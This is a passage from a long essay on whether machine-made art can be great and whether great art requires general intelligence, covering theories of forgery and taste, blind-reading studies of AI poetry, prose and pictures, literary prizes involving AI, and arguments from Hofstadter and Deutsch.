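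Dutton argued that every work of art is a performance in this sense, even an old painting in a museum, because it shows how somebody dealt with a problem. Fifteenth-century Italian painters had to give the Virgin a red robe and a blue cloak, and those colours are hard to harmonise. Ghirlandaio made the cloak smaller and greyer, while Filippino Lippi covered the robe with it completely. A viewer who doesn't know the rule can enjoy the colours but will miss part of what the painters achieved.

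A forgery, then, misrepresents an achievement. Van Meegeren did something difficult, but he was imitating in the twentieth century a style that had been new in the seventeenth. So even a perfect forgery would not be great in the way that a Vermeer is. Menard's achievement differs from Cervantes's too, since Menard had a finished novel to aim at. *Can Pierre Menard be the author of Don Quixote?* reports the philosopher Wreen's point that Menard had read Cervantes and meant to match him exactly, which makes him look like a peculiar kind of copyist. The monkey achieved nothing. Its sonnet resembles an example that Dutton borrowed from John Dewey, in which someone admires an object as a primitive carving and then discovers that it is an accident of nature. The object can still be jagged or graceful, but it can't be witty.

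Dutton wrote of art as *human* performance, so, read literally, his account would let a machine's novel be great only as an achievement of the people behind it. But he was contrasting art with things like driftwood and gave no argument that only people can achieve anything. He also expected technology to keep changing what people count as achievement. The engineer who skillfully varied a pianist's tempo would deserve credit for an achievement different in kind from the pianist's but not necessarily inferior. A program that found a satisfying way to resolve a tangled plot would at least seem to have solved a playwright's problem.

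A work made quickly can still be a great achievement. Dutton's own example of a profound achievement is Schubert's "Erlkönig", a song he associates with a single autumn afternoon in 1815. The philosopher Kendall Walton suggested to Dutton that if God is omnipotent, making the Grand Canyon was hardly an achievement, and that the same goes for the sped-up recording, because "the result is too easy to be impressive". A model that writes a story in seconds may seem to be in the same position, but God's canyon is unimpressive because God could not have failed. Language models fail often, so their successes at least need some explanation.

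To call a machine's novel great on this account, a critic has to know how it was made, including how much the program copied and how much an editor chose or rewrote. Dutton describes a comparable case, in which a musician announces an improvisation and then plays a piece prepared in advance. Every note is the musician's own, but the audience is wrong about what it has heard. If the developers of a machine's novel kept full records and released them, critics could learn within weeks how it was made. Without records, they might never find out.

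Mistakes of this kind can also spread. *Forgery and Aesthetic Understanding* argues that an undetected forgery may do much more harm than has been recognised, because it damages people's understanding of art and not just their view of one painting. Each van Meegeren forgery that experts accepted as a Vermeer made the next one look more authentic.

### The verdict of critics over time

Hume thought that beauty was a feeling in the observer, but that some people's feelings were a better guide than others'. He retold a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste the same wine. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. A good critic needs this delicacy, as well as good sense, practice, experience comparing works and freedom from prejudice. Such critics are rare,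 and their joint verdict is the standard of taste. Time makes great work easier to recognize because envy and fashion fade. Homer pleased people in Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he still pleased people in Paris and London.

Savile turned this into an explicit test. A work passes if it holds people's attention for long enough, under an appropriate interpretation and as a real part of the culture, so merely lasting on a museum shelf does not count. According to the London Review of Books, passing is a reason to believe that a work is great, since depth and beauty best explain why it lasted, but it is not the same as being great. Robson's *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time* also treats the test as a source of knowledge, and uses only examples that critics have agreed about for well over a century. Robson adds that failing the test proves little, since some works have vanished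 and critics have undervalued others because of the artist's sex, race or class. The Australian National University's *Art and Time* points out that many works people admire today were also forgotten for long periods.

This account gives no clear answer about the perfect forgery. Hume wanted critics to consider only the object in front of them, which favours the forgery. But he also wanted them to judge a work from the point of view of its intended audience, and van Meegeren's real audience was the experts he meant to fool. Savile was stricter and accepted only the best interpretation available when the work was made. Menard's chapters would therefore have to start their own test in the twentieth century, although Cervantes's identical words had passed long before. The reviewer thought this condition too severe because it seems to exclude the Bible, which people have reinterpreted ever since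 it was written. The monkey's sonnet could pass Hume's version if good critics kept returning to it.

A machine's novel could also pass the test of time, but nobody applying Robson's cautious standard to a novel from 2026 could be sure until after 2126. That delay would make such verdicts hard to use in training a model. Two other problems apply only to machines. First, the test depends on critics reading the work, and a program can write more novels than all critics could read. AARON's ever-changing images in Pittsburgh could not have passed any test of time. Second, critics who know that a machine wrote a novel may be prejudiced against it or in its favour. Hiding its authorship would meet Hume's demand for an unprejudiced critic, but critics would then lack the knowledge of its origins that Savile thought they needed.

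### A place in the history of art

Andy Warhol's *Brillo Boxes* are silk-screened plywood copies of soap-pad shipping cartons. Danto (1964), in *The Artworld*, asked why they are art when cartons that look just like them in a grocery store are not. He answered that seeing something as art takes "an atmosphere of artistic theory, a knowledge of the history of art", which looking alone cannot supply. *The Institutional Theory of Art* presents this as the first theory of its kind. George Dickie later proposed a similar definition, in which a work of art is an artefact on which somebody, acting on behalf of the artworld, has conferred "the status of candidate for appreciation".

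Both men were explaining what makes something art, and a bad painting is art too. It is a further claim that a work is great because of its place in art history, for example because it broke with what came before or because later artists followed it. Beardsley's objections to Dickie also count against this claim. A university president can grant tenure because definite rules give the president that power, but nobody holds a comparable office in the artworld. It is even harder to see who could have the authority to make a novel great. Dickie's definition is also circular, since the artworld is just the people who have dealings with works of art.

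Still, people care about a work's place in history, and the account explains why a perfect forgery falls short. A new Vermeer could influence other painters in the 1660s, but the same picture painted in 1937 came too late to change anything in Dutch art. On this account, Menard is also more than a copyist. Dapía reports in *Borges, Nelson Goodman, Arthur Danto* that Danto called Menard's *Quixote* an "extremely original work" with hardly a predecessor in literature. The monkey's sonnet has no place in history until somebody publishes it. Dickie thought that even a piece of driftwood could become an artefact once someone picked it up and hung it on a wall.

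A machine's work needs the same kind of help, and some works already get it. Helliwell (2022), in *Art-ificial*, concludes that some AI works are art by Dickie's definition because museums have exhibited them, journalists have written about them and Christie's has sold them. In each case people conferred the status. A program that chose works for a gallery would not be acting on behalf of the artworld, any more than a monkey in the same job would. Helliwell thinks that full participation in the artworld would probably require general AI, but a machine's work can be art without the machine participating in this way. Such recognition can come within months. A lasting place in the canon takes much longer, but a machine's novel might win one partly for being the first of its kind.

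### What a great work would reveal about its maker

Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain* is a factory-made urinal with one of the most secure places in twentieth-century art, but that doesn't show that the factory's workers were great sculptors. If greatness is a place in history, a great novel by a machine would tell us roughly as little about the machine. A lesser machine could win such a place nearly as easily as an AGI could, so the likelihood ratio in the evidence claim would be close to 1.

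If greatness is an achievement, a work's greatness does reveal something about its maker's abilities, but only because critics have to investigate those abilities before they can call the work great. If they learn that a program planned a long plot, noticed that the ending didn't work and rebuilt the middle to fix it, they have learned something about the program whether or not the novel is great. The reasoning can also become circular, because a critic who is convinced that only a general intelligence could achieve a great novel may refuse to count a machine's novel as an achievement until there is other evidence that the machine is generally intelligent.

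If it takes a century to judge whether a work is great, the judgment will come too late to be useful evidence of a machine's intelligence. By 2126, people will have found out by other means how intelligent the machines of 2026 were.

The experience account is the most useful for the evidence claim, because it lets critics first establish that a work is great and then ask what could have produced it. They can rule out chance. If a monkey types at random on 27 keys, the probability of any particular 600-character sonnet is about 1 in $10^{859}$, and there can't be nearly enough fine sonnets to make typing one of them likely. Wimsatt and Beardsley quoted a remark that the words of a poem "come out of a head, not out of a hat". The remaining explanations include copying, human help, a narrow talent for writing and a broad intelligence, and critics can't tell which is right by reading the work.

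People who put more trust in critics can rightly reply that critics sometimes recognise great work at once, from the page. Hume agreed that good writing wins applause "after a little time". In July 1855, a few weeks after the little-known Walt Whitman published *Leaves of Grass*, Ralph Waldo Emerson wrote to greet him "at the beginning of a great career". Emerson did this without waiting a century or asking how Whitman had written the poems, but he added that such a start must have had "a long foreground somewhere". That was a reasonable inference about a human poet, because people don't learn to write like that without years of preparation. With a machine, the long foreground might belong mostly to the writers whose work it was trained on.

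Bredius was also quick to declare a painting a masterpiece, and it was a forged Vermeer. People remember Emerson's letter to Whitman because later readers agreed with it, and they have forgotten most of the early praise that later readers didn't share. Hume warned that a "flutter or hurry of thought" disturbs a first reading, and he advised reading an important work more than once. An early verdict is best treated as a forecast of later ones, and it is a fairly good forecast if several experienced critics reach it independently after rereading. A group of critics could do this for a machine's novel in a few months, without knowing who or what had written it. They would still need the developers' records to find out how much of the novel's quality came from the machine.

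## What machine-made art has achieved so far

Nobody seems to have run such a test on a machine's novel. Researchers have instead shown people poems, short passages of prose, music and drawings without revealing which came from a machine. Prize juries have also honoured works that contain machine-written text, sometimes without knowing it. The value of this evidence depends mostly on who the judges were and which human works the machine's work was compared with.

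### Poems and prose in blind tests

*AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (Porter and Machery, 2024) reports the best-known blind test of poetry, which used the now-outdated ChatGPT 3.5. Each of 1,634 people read ten poems, five by one well-known poet, such as Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson or Sylvia Plath, and five that the program wrote in that poet's style. The test used the first poems the program produced, without selecting the best. Readers identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance. In a second experiment, 696 people rated the poems and gave the program's poems higher marks overall.

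Most of these readers knew little about poetry. Porter and Machery suggest that the machine's poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence produced by a program. The computer scientist Ernest Davis was harsher in a reply titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. If Davis is right, readers took the machine's poems for human work and liked them because they could not tell good poetry from bad.

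In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) used much better judges. They recruited writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes to write passages of up to 450 words, each in the voice of one of 50 celebrated authors, among them Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. The writers worked from detailed descriptions of each passage's content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024, got the same assignment. Then 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a machine, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The writers also served as judges, but never of their own work.

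When the models worked only from a prompt, the trained readers mostly preferred the human passages. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT for 30 of the authors by continuing its training on each author's complete works. After that, both groups mostly preferred the machine's passages.

The paper reports these results as odds ratios, which make the preferences look more lopsided than they were. It divides the odds that a judge chose the machine's passage by the odds that the judge chose the person's. Judges had to choose one or the other, so the second figure is just the first turned upside down, and dividing by it squares the ordinary odds. If $p$ is the chance that a judge chose the machine's passage, then

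$$\text{odds ratio} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

For trained readers judging the quality of prompted passages, the odds ratio was 0.13. This means they chose the machine's passage about 27% of the time, although the ratio could be misread as an eightfold preference for human writing. In the table below, the fine-tuned figures are the paper's own, and the prompted ones come from applying the formula to its odds ratios.

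| Chance of choosing the machine's passage | Quality, prompted | Quality, fine-tuned | Style, prompted | Style, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained readers | 27% | 58% | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | 57% | 70% | 51% | 80% |

The 58% is the most interesting number here because it comes from trained readers who did not know the source of the writing. It is a narrow win, with an uncertainty range of about 52% to 63%. But these readers agreed fairly well. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.67 on the quality of the fine-tuned passages. General readers scored only 0.12, so their larger preference for the machine is an average of very different tastes.

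Fine-tuning seems to have worked by removing the habits that make a language model's writing recognizable. Pangram, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained readers had tended to reject the passages that Pangram rated most machine-like. Clichés explained only about 16% of this effect, so something else in the prose was putting readers off as well.

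The models competed against talented writers imitating Han Kang, so their win doesn't show that they could beat Han Kang herself. Few writers do their best work when assigned to imitate someone else. Writing a 450-word passage also avoids most of what makes a novel hard to write, and the researchers supplied the content. The fine-tuned models learned from each author's complete works, which puts them in something like van Meegeren's position, and Dutton would credit much of the achievement to the author they imitated. Still, the study is evidence against the view that only untrained readers could prefer a machine's prose, and it would be cheap to repeat. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, not counting the work of turning raw output into a book.

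Results for music seem closer to those for Porter and Machery's poems. Cao cites a 2026 study by Chen and Collins in which listeners rated AI-generated music about as highly as human compositions for the aesthetic experience it gave and the emotion it conveyed. Ratings like these measure whether people like a work or whether it passes as human-made.

### Ideas and pictures

Psychologists often test creativity by asking people for unusual uses of an everyday object such as a brick. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o on this test with 81 psychology students, divided into a more creative and a less creative group. GPT-4o's originality fell between that of the two groups. Its scores clustered around the student average, and it produced neither the least original ideas nor the most original ones.

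Earlier studies that Domanti and colleagues collected differ on whether people or models do better on average, but several found that the best people match or beat the models. In a comparison of 100 people with six chatbots, the two groups scored equally, but 9% of the people beat the chatbots. In another, with 256 people and three chatbots, the chatbots scored higher on average, but the best people matched or beat them. Great art depends on the top of the range, so a model with a good average and a low ceiling would be a poor candidate for making it. These tests are far from art, however, because they ask only for ideas, such as a clever use for a brick, which are worth little unless someone develops them.

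Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, came closer to art by asking for drawings. They showed 12 abstract shapes to 27 visual artists and 26 other people, who imagined pictures based on the shapes and drew one for each. The researchers then fine-tuned a version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on the human drawings and gave it the same shapes. In one condition the prompt also included a person's idea for the picture, and in the other it did not. Online, 255 people each rated 120 pictures for qualities such as originality, vividness and beauty, without knowing their source.

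The artists' pictures ranked first, followed by the non-artists' pictures, the program's pictures based on human ideas, and the program's pictures made without them. On the study's combined creativity score, the program without human ideas trailed the artists by 0.97 points, more than twice the 0.42-point gap between the artists and the non-artists. With human ideas, the program did not differ significantly from the non-artists. So the program could carry out an ordinary person's idea about as well as that person could, but it had trouble coming up with ideas, which is the part of the work that matters most for origination.

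The study tested only one family of image generators, and an ageing one. It also asked for sketches based on odd shapes, which is not how people normally use such programs. A newer generator could get its ideas from a connected language model, and the study doesn't show how well that would have worked. The experiment therefore doesn't justify the word "persisting" in the title.

Experts on a particular style are harder to please than online raters. In *The Art That Poses Back*, Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026) asked twelve living artists for three works each and had ChatGPT make two new pictures based on each work, for a total of 72. They prompted it to keep the artist's spirit, technique and style but change the composition and concept. On a scale of 1 to 10, the artists gave the results an average of 3.58 for how far they recognised their own artistic language and 4.83 for aesthetic or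 artistic value. The artists found the pictures lacking in depth, context and purpose, and more like an approximate quotation than a work that could move anyone.

The artists knew that ChatGPT had made the pictures, and few people enjoy seeing a machine imitate them. The study included no human imitations, so nobody knows whether a skilled art student would have earned more than 4.83. Some of the originals were sculptures and installations, which a flat picture can hardly match. As a second check that did not depend on anyone's feelings, Dinu and colleagues used five computer-vision models to measure how far each imitation was from its original. The imitations were very close in texture and colour, but much further away in composition and fine detail.

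They also point out that a style grade of 3.58 corresponds to a distance of 0.642 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost exactly the 0.648 that one of the five models produced. This is probably a coincidence, because the artists' grades and the model's distances are on different scales. The models' results also varied, with two others producing distances of around 0.45, so one of the five was likely to fall near the artists' figure.

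### Variety, and who picks the best

A model whose average story is mediocre might still produce a great one in a million attempts, but that depends on how much its stories differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 25 language models each wrote a metaphor about time 50 times. Almost all of the 1,250 answers fell into two groups, a larger one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver. The models came from different companies, so using a second model would have added little variety. They probably learn from similar texts and similar ratings.

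*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an experiment in which some writers received ideas from a language model for very short stories. Readers rated these stories more highly than stories by writers who had worked alone, but the stories written with the model's ideas were also more similar to one another.

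Models tend to produce this kind of sameness when given plain requests, but it may not be a limit on what they can do. Fine-tuning on one author's books made ChatGPT sound like that author, though a person had to choose the author. Without such direction, the models of 2025 returned to similar output.

Even when models write varied stories, someone has to pick out the good ones, and the results so far are discouraging for giving that job to another model. When Rondini and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the drawings in their study, it gave higher scores than people did in every category and showed no significant difference overall between human and machine pictures. It gave lower scores to the pictures made without human ideas, but those scores were still much higher than people's. The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* reports a first impression that the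 AI-written entries were "not slop" but, like much human fiction, not especially good either, while ChatGPT rated them very highly.

### What the label does

Outside experiments, readers usually know or suspect when a machine has written something. To measure how this affects their judgment, researchers keep the work the same and change the label. In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-generated pictures, each randomly labelled as made by a person or by AI. People rated those labelled as human-made higher for liking, beauty, profundity and worth. In Porter and Machery's second experiment, readers rated poems lower, including those by famous poets, when told that AI had written them.

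Dinu and colleagues survey a mixed literature. They report that artists who use AI often get a good reception, and that one study found people preferred AI-generated pictures even though they could tell which they were. Labeling art as AI-made seems to lower its ratings in many settings, but no fixed correction would turn those ratings into the ones a blind review would give.

This makes the reception of Altman's story hard to use as evidence, because everyone who reviewed it knew a machine had written it. Jeanette Winterson, writing in *The Guardian* in March 2025, called it "beautiful and moving" and was interested in it because it came from a different kind of mind. The critic in *The Spectator*, who preferred toothpaste packaging to the story, also knew its origin. Either of them might have judged the same 1,184 words differently if a magazine had published them under a stranger's name.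 No one has reported a blind reading, which was possible only before Altman posted the story.

### Prizes

Literary prizes come closer than experiments to the judgement of critics, since juries read whole works and compare them with serious competition. But the amount of machine work varies enormously from winner to winner, a difficulty that experiments avoid. Yu keeps a list of such cases, with what is known about each, in *Award-Winning AI Literature*. The table below draws mainly on that list and runs roughly from the smallest machine contribution to the largest.

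| Work | Recognition | What the program supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Shamizui, "Genome Tower" | Hoshi Shinichi award, Grand Prix, 2026 | Apparently only the name of an invented disease |
| Philippe Jaenada, *L'Inconnue du quai de Javel* | Prix Goncourt, 2026 | One complete sentence, some absurd answers that the novel mocks, and help with technical research |
| Rie Kudan, *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* | Akutagawa Prize, 2024 | About one page out of 143, used for the replies of an AI in the novel |
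| Rino Takinouchi, "Erinnerung" | Hoshi Shinichi award, Excellence Award, 2026 | First material, which Takinouchi corrected, extended and gave a new ending |
| Liza Gennart, *Výsledky vzniku* | Zlatá vlna, a Slovak poetry prize, 2021 | The poems, which two people selected and lightly edited |
| Shen Yang, "The Land of Machine Memories" | Second prize in a Chinese science-fiction contest, 2023 | Title, prose, pictures and pen name, over 66 rounds of prompting |
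| *Modest Skill "Tidying Up" Is the Strongest!* | AlphaPolis fantasy award, Grand Prize and Reader's Choice, 2025 | A large majority of the text, by the author's account |

The most famous prizes are near the top of the table, among the works to which AI contributed least. Jaenada won France's leading literary prize on 3 November 2026 and spoke about ChatGPT on the radio the next day. According to Blick's *Philippe Jaenada assume avoir utilisé l'IA pour «L'Inconnue du quai de Javel»* (2026), he included one sentence written entirely by ChatGPT in his very long novel to play with the reader, and told only the jury which one it was. That sentence cannot account for the novel's merits, whatever they are. Jaenada argued that writers should tame AI without letting it replace them.

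Accounts of this kind depend on the author's memory and honesty. After winning, Kudan told reporters that a small portion of the novel came word for word from ChatGPT, according to Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT Helped Write This Award-Winning Japanese Novel*. Kudan first estimated the share at about 5%, but later said it was the single page listed in the table.

Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award, named after a science-fiction writer, is the best place to see how common AI-assisted fiction has become. Its rules accept entries by non-humans if they have a guardian or agent whom the organisers can contact. Nikkei's *日経「星新一賞」グランプリに しゃみずい 氏* (2026) reports that the award received 2,107 entries and judged 491 of them (about 23%) to be partly AI-created, up from 93 of 1,657 (about 6%) the year before. Three of the four winners in the general division, including the Grand Prix, had used AI in the process.

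AI-assisted entries won three of the four prizes despite making up less than a quarter of the field. This is not clear evidence of a triumph for machines, because the award counts an invented disease name as AI use, just as it does a machine-written first draft, and four winners are too few to show a trend. Yu reports that the third of these winners, En Shijima, described the work as closer to choosing than to writing, so at least one jury has honoured a story in which the author's main job may have been selection.

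Two works lower in the table did rely on machines for most of their text. The contest that gave Shen second prize was a nearly blind test, because an organiser invited the entry and hid the experiment from the judges. But 18 stories shared second prize, and 90 of about 200 entries won something, so the result shows only that the judges found the story better than average. The AlphaPolis case is evidence of popularity, because readers and the jury both chose a web novel about an office worker with a talent for tidying up. Automaton's *AI-generated isekai novel that won a literary contest Grand Prize* reports that AlphaPolis then updated its guidelines to ban AI-generated works and cancelled the print edition and the comic-book version. In their 2025 study, Chakrabarty and colleagues thought it was only a matter of time before models could sustain a long narrative by themselves. Readers of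 web fiction were already voting for long works that a person and a program had made together.

In 2022 Jason Allen won a fine-art competition at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which he made with the image generator Midjourney, and the prize was disputed. The US Copyright Office later refused to register the image because, according to Domanti and colleagues, the human and machine contributions could not be separated.

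### Accusations

Several well-publicised cases from 2026 are evidence about readers and detection software rather than machines. The Zimbabwean author Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing for the short story "The Blue Fighter". In October the journalist Vauhini Vara wrote in *The Atlantic* that the story might be machine-made. allAfrica's *It's My Work, I Stand By It* (2026) reported that, according to Yu, the detection software Pangram had flagged almost all of it, and that Vara thought it bad, "maudlin and full of tired tropes". Kundizeza denied using AI.

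The prize's trustees ordered a review. An independent forensic investigator examined the metadata of four drafts, which showed up to 27 hours of writing and editing, and the reviewers interviewed the author, the judges and the story's first publisher. On 11 November the Caine Prize announced on its *Press* page that the review had found no evidence of generative AI and that the award stood. It added that detection tools alone are not a reliable way to tell who wrote something.

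In the experiment with MFA writers, Pangram wrongly flagged none of the human passages. Those passages came from graduates of leading American writing programmes, though, and a tool that works on them may do worse on a Zimbabwean writer's English. Kejera raised the same worry about the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) quotes a Bluesky post that described Jamir Nazir's winning story as a "Turing Test of sorts". But the Commonwealth Foundation investigated and, Dancey-Downs reports, was satisfied that Nazir had not used AI. It later named him the overall winner.

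Readers can therefore mistake human stories for AI writing, and suspicion can fall on a style that some readers dislike. In another 2026 case, Thélyson Orélien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir* won the Prix du Roman Fnac, then disappeared from the Goncourt selection after accusations of AI use. Its Canadian publisher, Boréal, cut ties with Orélien, reportedly after an outside review found traces of AI in the metadata of working documents. Yu notes that Boréal still did not know how much AI had contributed. Orélien admitted using AI for research and plagiarizing in earlier work, but denied that AI had written any of the novel. Nobody has established how much of the novel, if any, AI wrote, so the prize is not clear evidence of what machines can write.

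### Has a machine made anything great?

None of this work compares a machine's art with the best in its form. Porter and Machery included Shakespeare, but their readers weren't qualified to rank him. The trained readers who preferred prose from fine-tuned models were comparing it with other imitations. The artists who comfortably beat the program in the drawing study were 27 volunteers working with a set of abstract shapes. The most a machine has done under good conditions is write a short passage in a borrowed style slightly better than a trained writer.

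Outside the laboratory, no work that a machine made unaided seems to have won wide recognition as great. The Mila story received the warmest serious praise, but Winterson's words for it, "beautiful and moving", are ones that reviewers use for many good stories each year. The highest honour for a text written mostly by machine may be the Slovak prize for the year's best original poetry book, but two people trained Gennart's model on 2,108 Slovak works and then chose which of its poems to include. In nearly every other case too, someone chose the subject, threw away failures or rewrote the ending.

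This record lags behind the technology, which is one reason for caution. Most of the experiments tested models from 2022 to 2024, and blind judges have seen hardly any work by the newest ones. Critics who avoid machine-made fiction, or mark it down because of the label, could also miss something good. But the companies that build the models have a strong reason to publicise a masterpiece if they have one, and in 2025 Altman chose to publicise the Mila story.

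## The argument that great art requires general intelligence

If no machine has yet made anything great, one possible reason is that no machine has yet had the general intelligence that great art requires. This is the necessity claim. Its defenders usually point to how much an artist has to be able to do. Set out in premises, the argument runs:

1. Nothing can originate great art without understanding people, knowing a lot about the world, planning far ahead and judging its own work.
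2. Anything that has all of these abilities has general intelligence.
3. Therefore, whatever originates great art has general intelligence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. The premises are most plausible for long novels, but Bashō's haiku are great art too, and writing seventeen syllables doesn't require planning far ahead. Since the argument claims that all great art requires general intelligence, one great haiku by a narrow program would refute it, even if no narrow program could ever write a great novel. A careful defender would limit the claim to large works.

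### What a long novel demands

In George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, an ambitious young doctor named Lydgate marries a woman he has misjudged, falls into debt and accepts a loan from the banker Bulstrode. A man who has been blackmailing Bulstrode then dies while Lydgate is treating him, and the town decides that the loan was a bribe.

To write this, Eliot had to know what each character wanted and what each knew about the others. If a novel has 20 characters and 10 secrets, there are 200 facts about who knows which secret. If it also matters whether one character knows that another knows, there are 20 × 19 × 10, or 3,800 more. Eliot also needed wide knowledge, and she filled a notebook with material on medicine and politics around 1830. She had to plan the scandal, because the town has to distrust Lydgate long before it has a reason to accuse him. She also judged her own work, and decided to join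 two stories she had begun separately, one about the town and the other about an idealistic young woman, Dorothea Brooke.

An engineering student's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A long-novel coordinate system, used in reverse*, divides the demands differently, into eight layers: prose, narration, structure, character, the world of the story, theme, relation to a genre, and what readers remember years later. The student thinks that a novel that fails in one layer can't make up for it in another, and that AI-written novels fail in several. For example, a writer using an unreliable narrator must keep what happened separate from what the narrator believes happened, and the programs mix up the two. They also tend to give away the answer halfway through a passage meant to be suspenseful. Most of the evidence is the student's own reading.

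The essay also cites experiments from the LongWriter project, in which many language models struggled to write more than about 2,000 words at a time. The researchers blamed this mainly on a shortage of long examples in the models' later training. If they were right, the failure is weak evidence about whether long novels need general intelligence.

People have also written great novels without fully having all four abilities. In *Don Quixote*, a thief steals Sancho Panza's donkey, and Sancho is soon riding it again without any explanation. Kafka's *The Castle* stops in the middle of a sentence. Thomas Wolfe relied on his editor to cut his enormous manuscripts into shape. These examples show that a novel can be great despite its author's serious weakness in planning or judgment, though not that a novelist could do without either ability, since these writers did plan and judge to some extent.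 They also show that someone else can do part of the judging. But if a person does it by choosing among a program's drafts, that person deserves part of the credit for originating the work.

### Whether these abilities add up to general intelligence

A general AI can also learn tasks it wasn't built for, and none of the four abilities guarantees that. A program might understand Lydgate perfectly and plan his ruin over hundreds of pages, yet be unable to learn chess or run a real hospital.

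A defender can answer that a novel can be about anything. Eliot had to know about medicine, banking and elections, and Melville had to know about whaling. A program that could write great novels on any subject would have to know about nearly everything people do. But a novelist needs to know less about medicine than a doctor does. Eliot had to know what it is like to be an unpopular doctor and what his rivals would say about him, but she didn't need to be able to treat a fever. So the program would need broad knowledge, but not necessarily the skills that usually go with it.

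We can't tell from human history whether a great novel could be written without general intelligence, because every novelist so far, good or bad, has had it. Anyone who claims it is necessary needs a reason why a machine couldn't write a great novel without it.

### Hofstadter's music box

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a version of this argument in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about minds, music and formal logic. He asked whether a computer program would ever write beautiful music, and answered, "Yes, but not soon." Music, he wrote, is a language of emotions, so no program could write anything beautiful until it had emotions as complex as ours. Until then, programs could only produce "forgeries" that imitate the grammar of earlier music. He scorned the idea that a cheap "music box" might soon produce the pieces Chopin or Bach would have written if they had lived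 longer. To do that, a program would have to wander the world on its own, "fighting its way through the maze of life", and have known grief, hope and loneliness. The passage appears in Unearned Wisdom's *Gödel, Escher, Bach and A.I.*

Hofstadter connected emotion to intelligence through his view of where emotions come from. He thought that nobody could program them directly, and that the idea of a subroutine for falling in love was absurd. A machine would acquire emotions as by-products of the way its whole mind was organised. He therefore argued that beautiful music requires complex emotions, and that complex emotions require a complete mind. The second claim is fairly plausible. Grief, for instance, involves remembering someone, having expected a future with them and knowing that it will not happen, and a program that could do all of that would already have a good deal of general intelligence.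 The first claim is weaker, because listeners have only the notes to go by, and Hofstadter gives no reason why only someone who has grieved could find notes that sound like grief. In *Sounds Like Bach*, he wrote that he later had doubts after playing a computer's imitation of a Chopin mazurka.

His 1979 view supports the claim that general intelligence is necessary for great art, but not the claim that it is sufficient. He expected an AI's body, or lack of one, to affect it so deeply that it would probably have "enormously different perspectives" on what matters. Such a program might compose music that meant a great deal to it and nothing to us. He also wondered whether there could be music that is to Bach what Bach is to folk tunes, and whether he could understand it.

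### Deutsch on explanation and beauty

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, thinks creativity is what separates general intelligence from other software. By creativity he means making new explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and that they can't derive explanations from data alone. For him, a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would ruin it.

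Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, contrasts general AI with chess programs. A chess program has a fixed goal, and every improvement since Turing's 1948 design has come from confining the search more tightly to moves likely to reach that goal. A general AI could learn to win at chess, but it could also refuse to play, invent a different game, or give up a winning position for a more interesting one. It would treat its own goals as ideas, open to criticism like any others. Deutsch concludes that programmers can't create such a mind by setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

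He also thinks beauty is partly objective. OnFiction's *David Deutsch on Objective Beauty* (2012) summarises his argument, which starts from the fact that people find flowers beautiful. Flowers evolved to attract insects, and people share no relevant history with insects. Deutsch also rejects the idea that we are simply born liking certain colours and shapes. He infers that there are two kinds of beauty, a *parochial* kind that depends on a species, culture or individual, and a universal kind that artists discover much as scientists discover laws. He regards fiction as the clearest case of art that seeks good explanations, because a good story explains its events well. In *Middlemarch*, for example, Lydgate's ruin would no longer make sense if he were less proud or had no debts.

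If writing a great novel means making new explanations, and only general intelligences can do that, the necessity claim is true of novels. Deutsch's own example of flowers makes it hard to extend the claim to beauty in general. Evolution produced flowers, and evolution has no intelligence. If flowers have universal beauty, then something without a mind can produce it, and Deutsch's case for the necessity claim has to rest on explanation alone. That case leaves out a lot of art, since it is hard to say what a work such as a Bach fugue explains.

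Deutsch supports the sufficiency claim more firmly. In a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he wrote that a program lacking even one cognitive ability characteristic of people would not, by definition, be an AGI. The ability to make art is characteristic of people, although the ability to make great art isn't. But he also holds that any human mind can think whatever an AGI can, given enough time and memory, so he has no reason to think any work of art is permanently beyond an AGI. He also argues that the laws of physics let a general-purpose computer imitate any physical process, including whatever happens in a novelist's brain. If he is right, *Narrative Creativity* is wrong to claim that the kind of creativity it teaches will always be "mechanically impossible" for computer AI.

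An AGI of Deutsch's kind might never write a novel because it might not want to. Its failure to produce great art would not show that it wasn't an AGI, so the sufficiency claim would be of little use as a test. Machine Learning Street Talk's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* similarly says that AI without creative power "will never be intelligent". This makes creativity a requirement for intelligence, which is different from the necessity claim that great art requires general intelligence.

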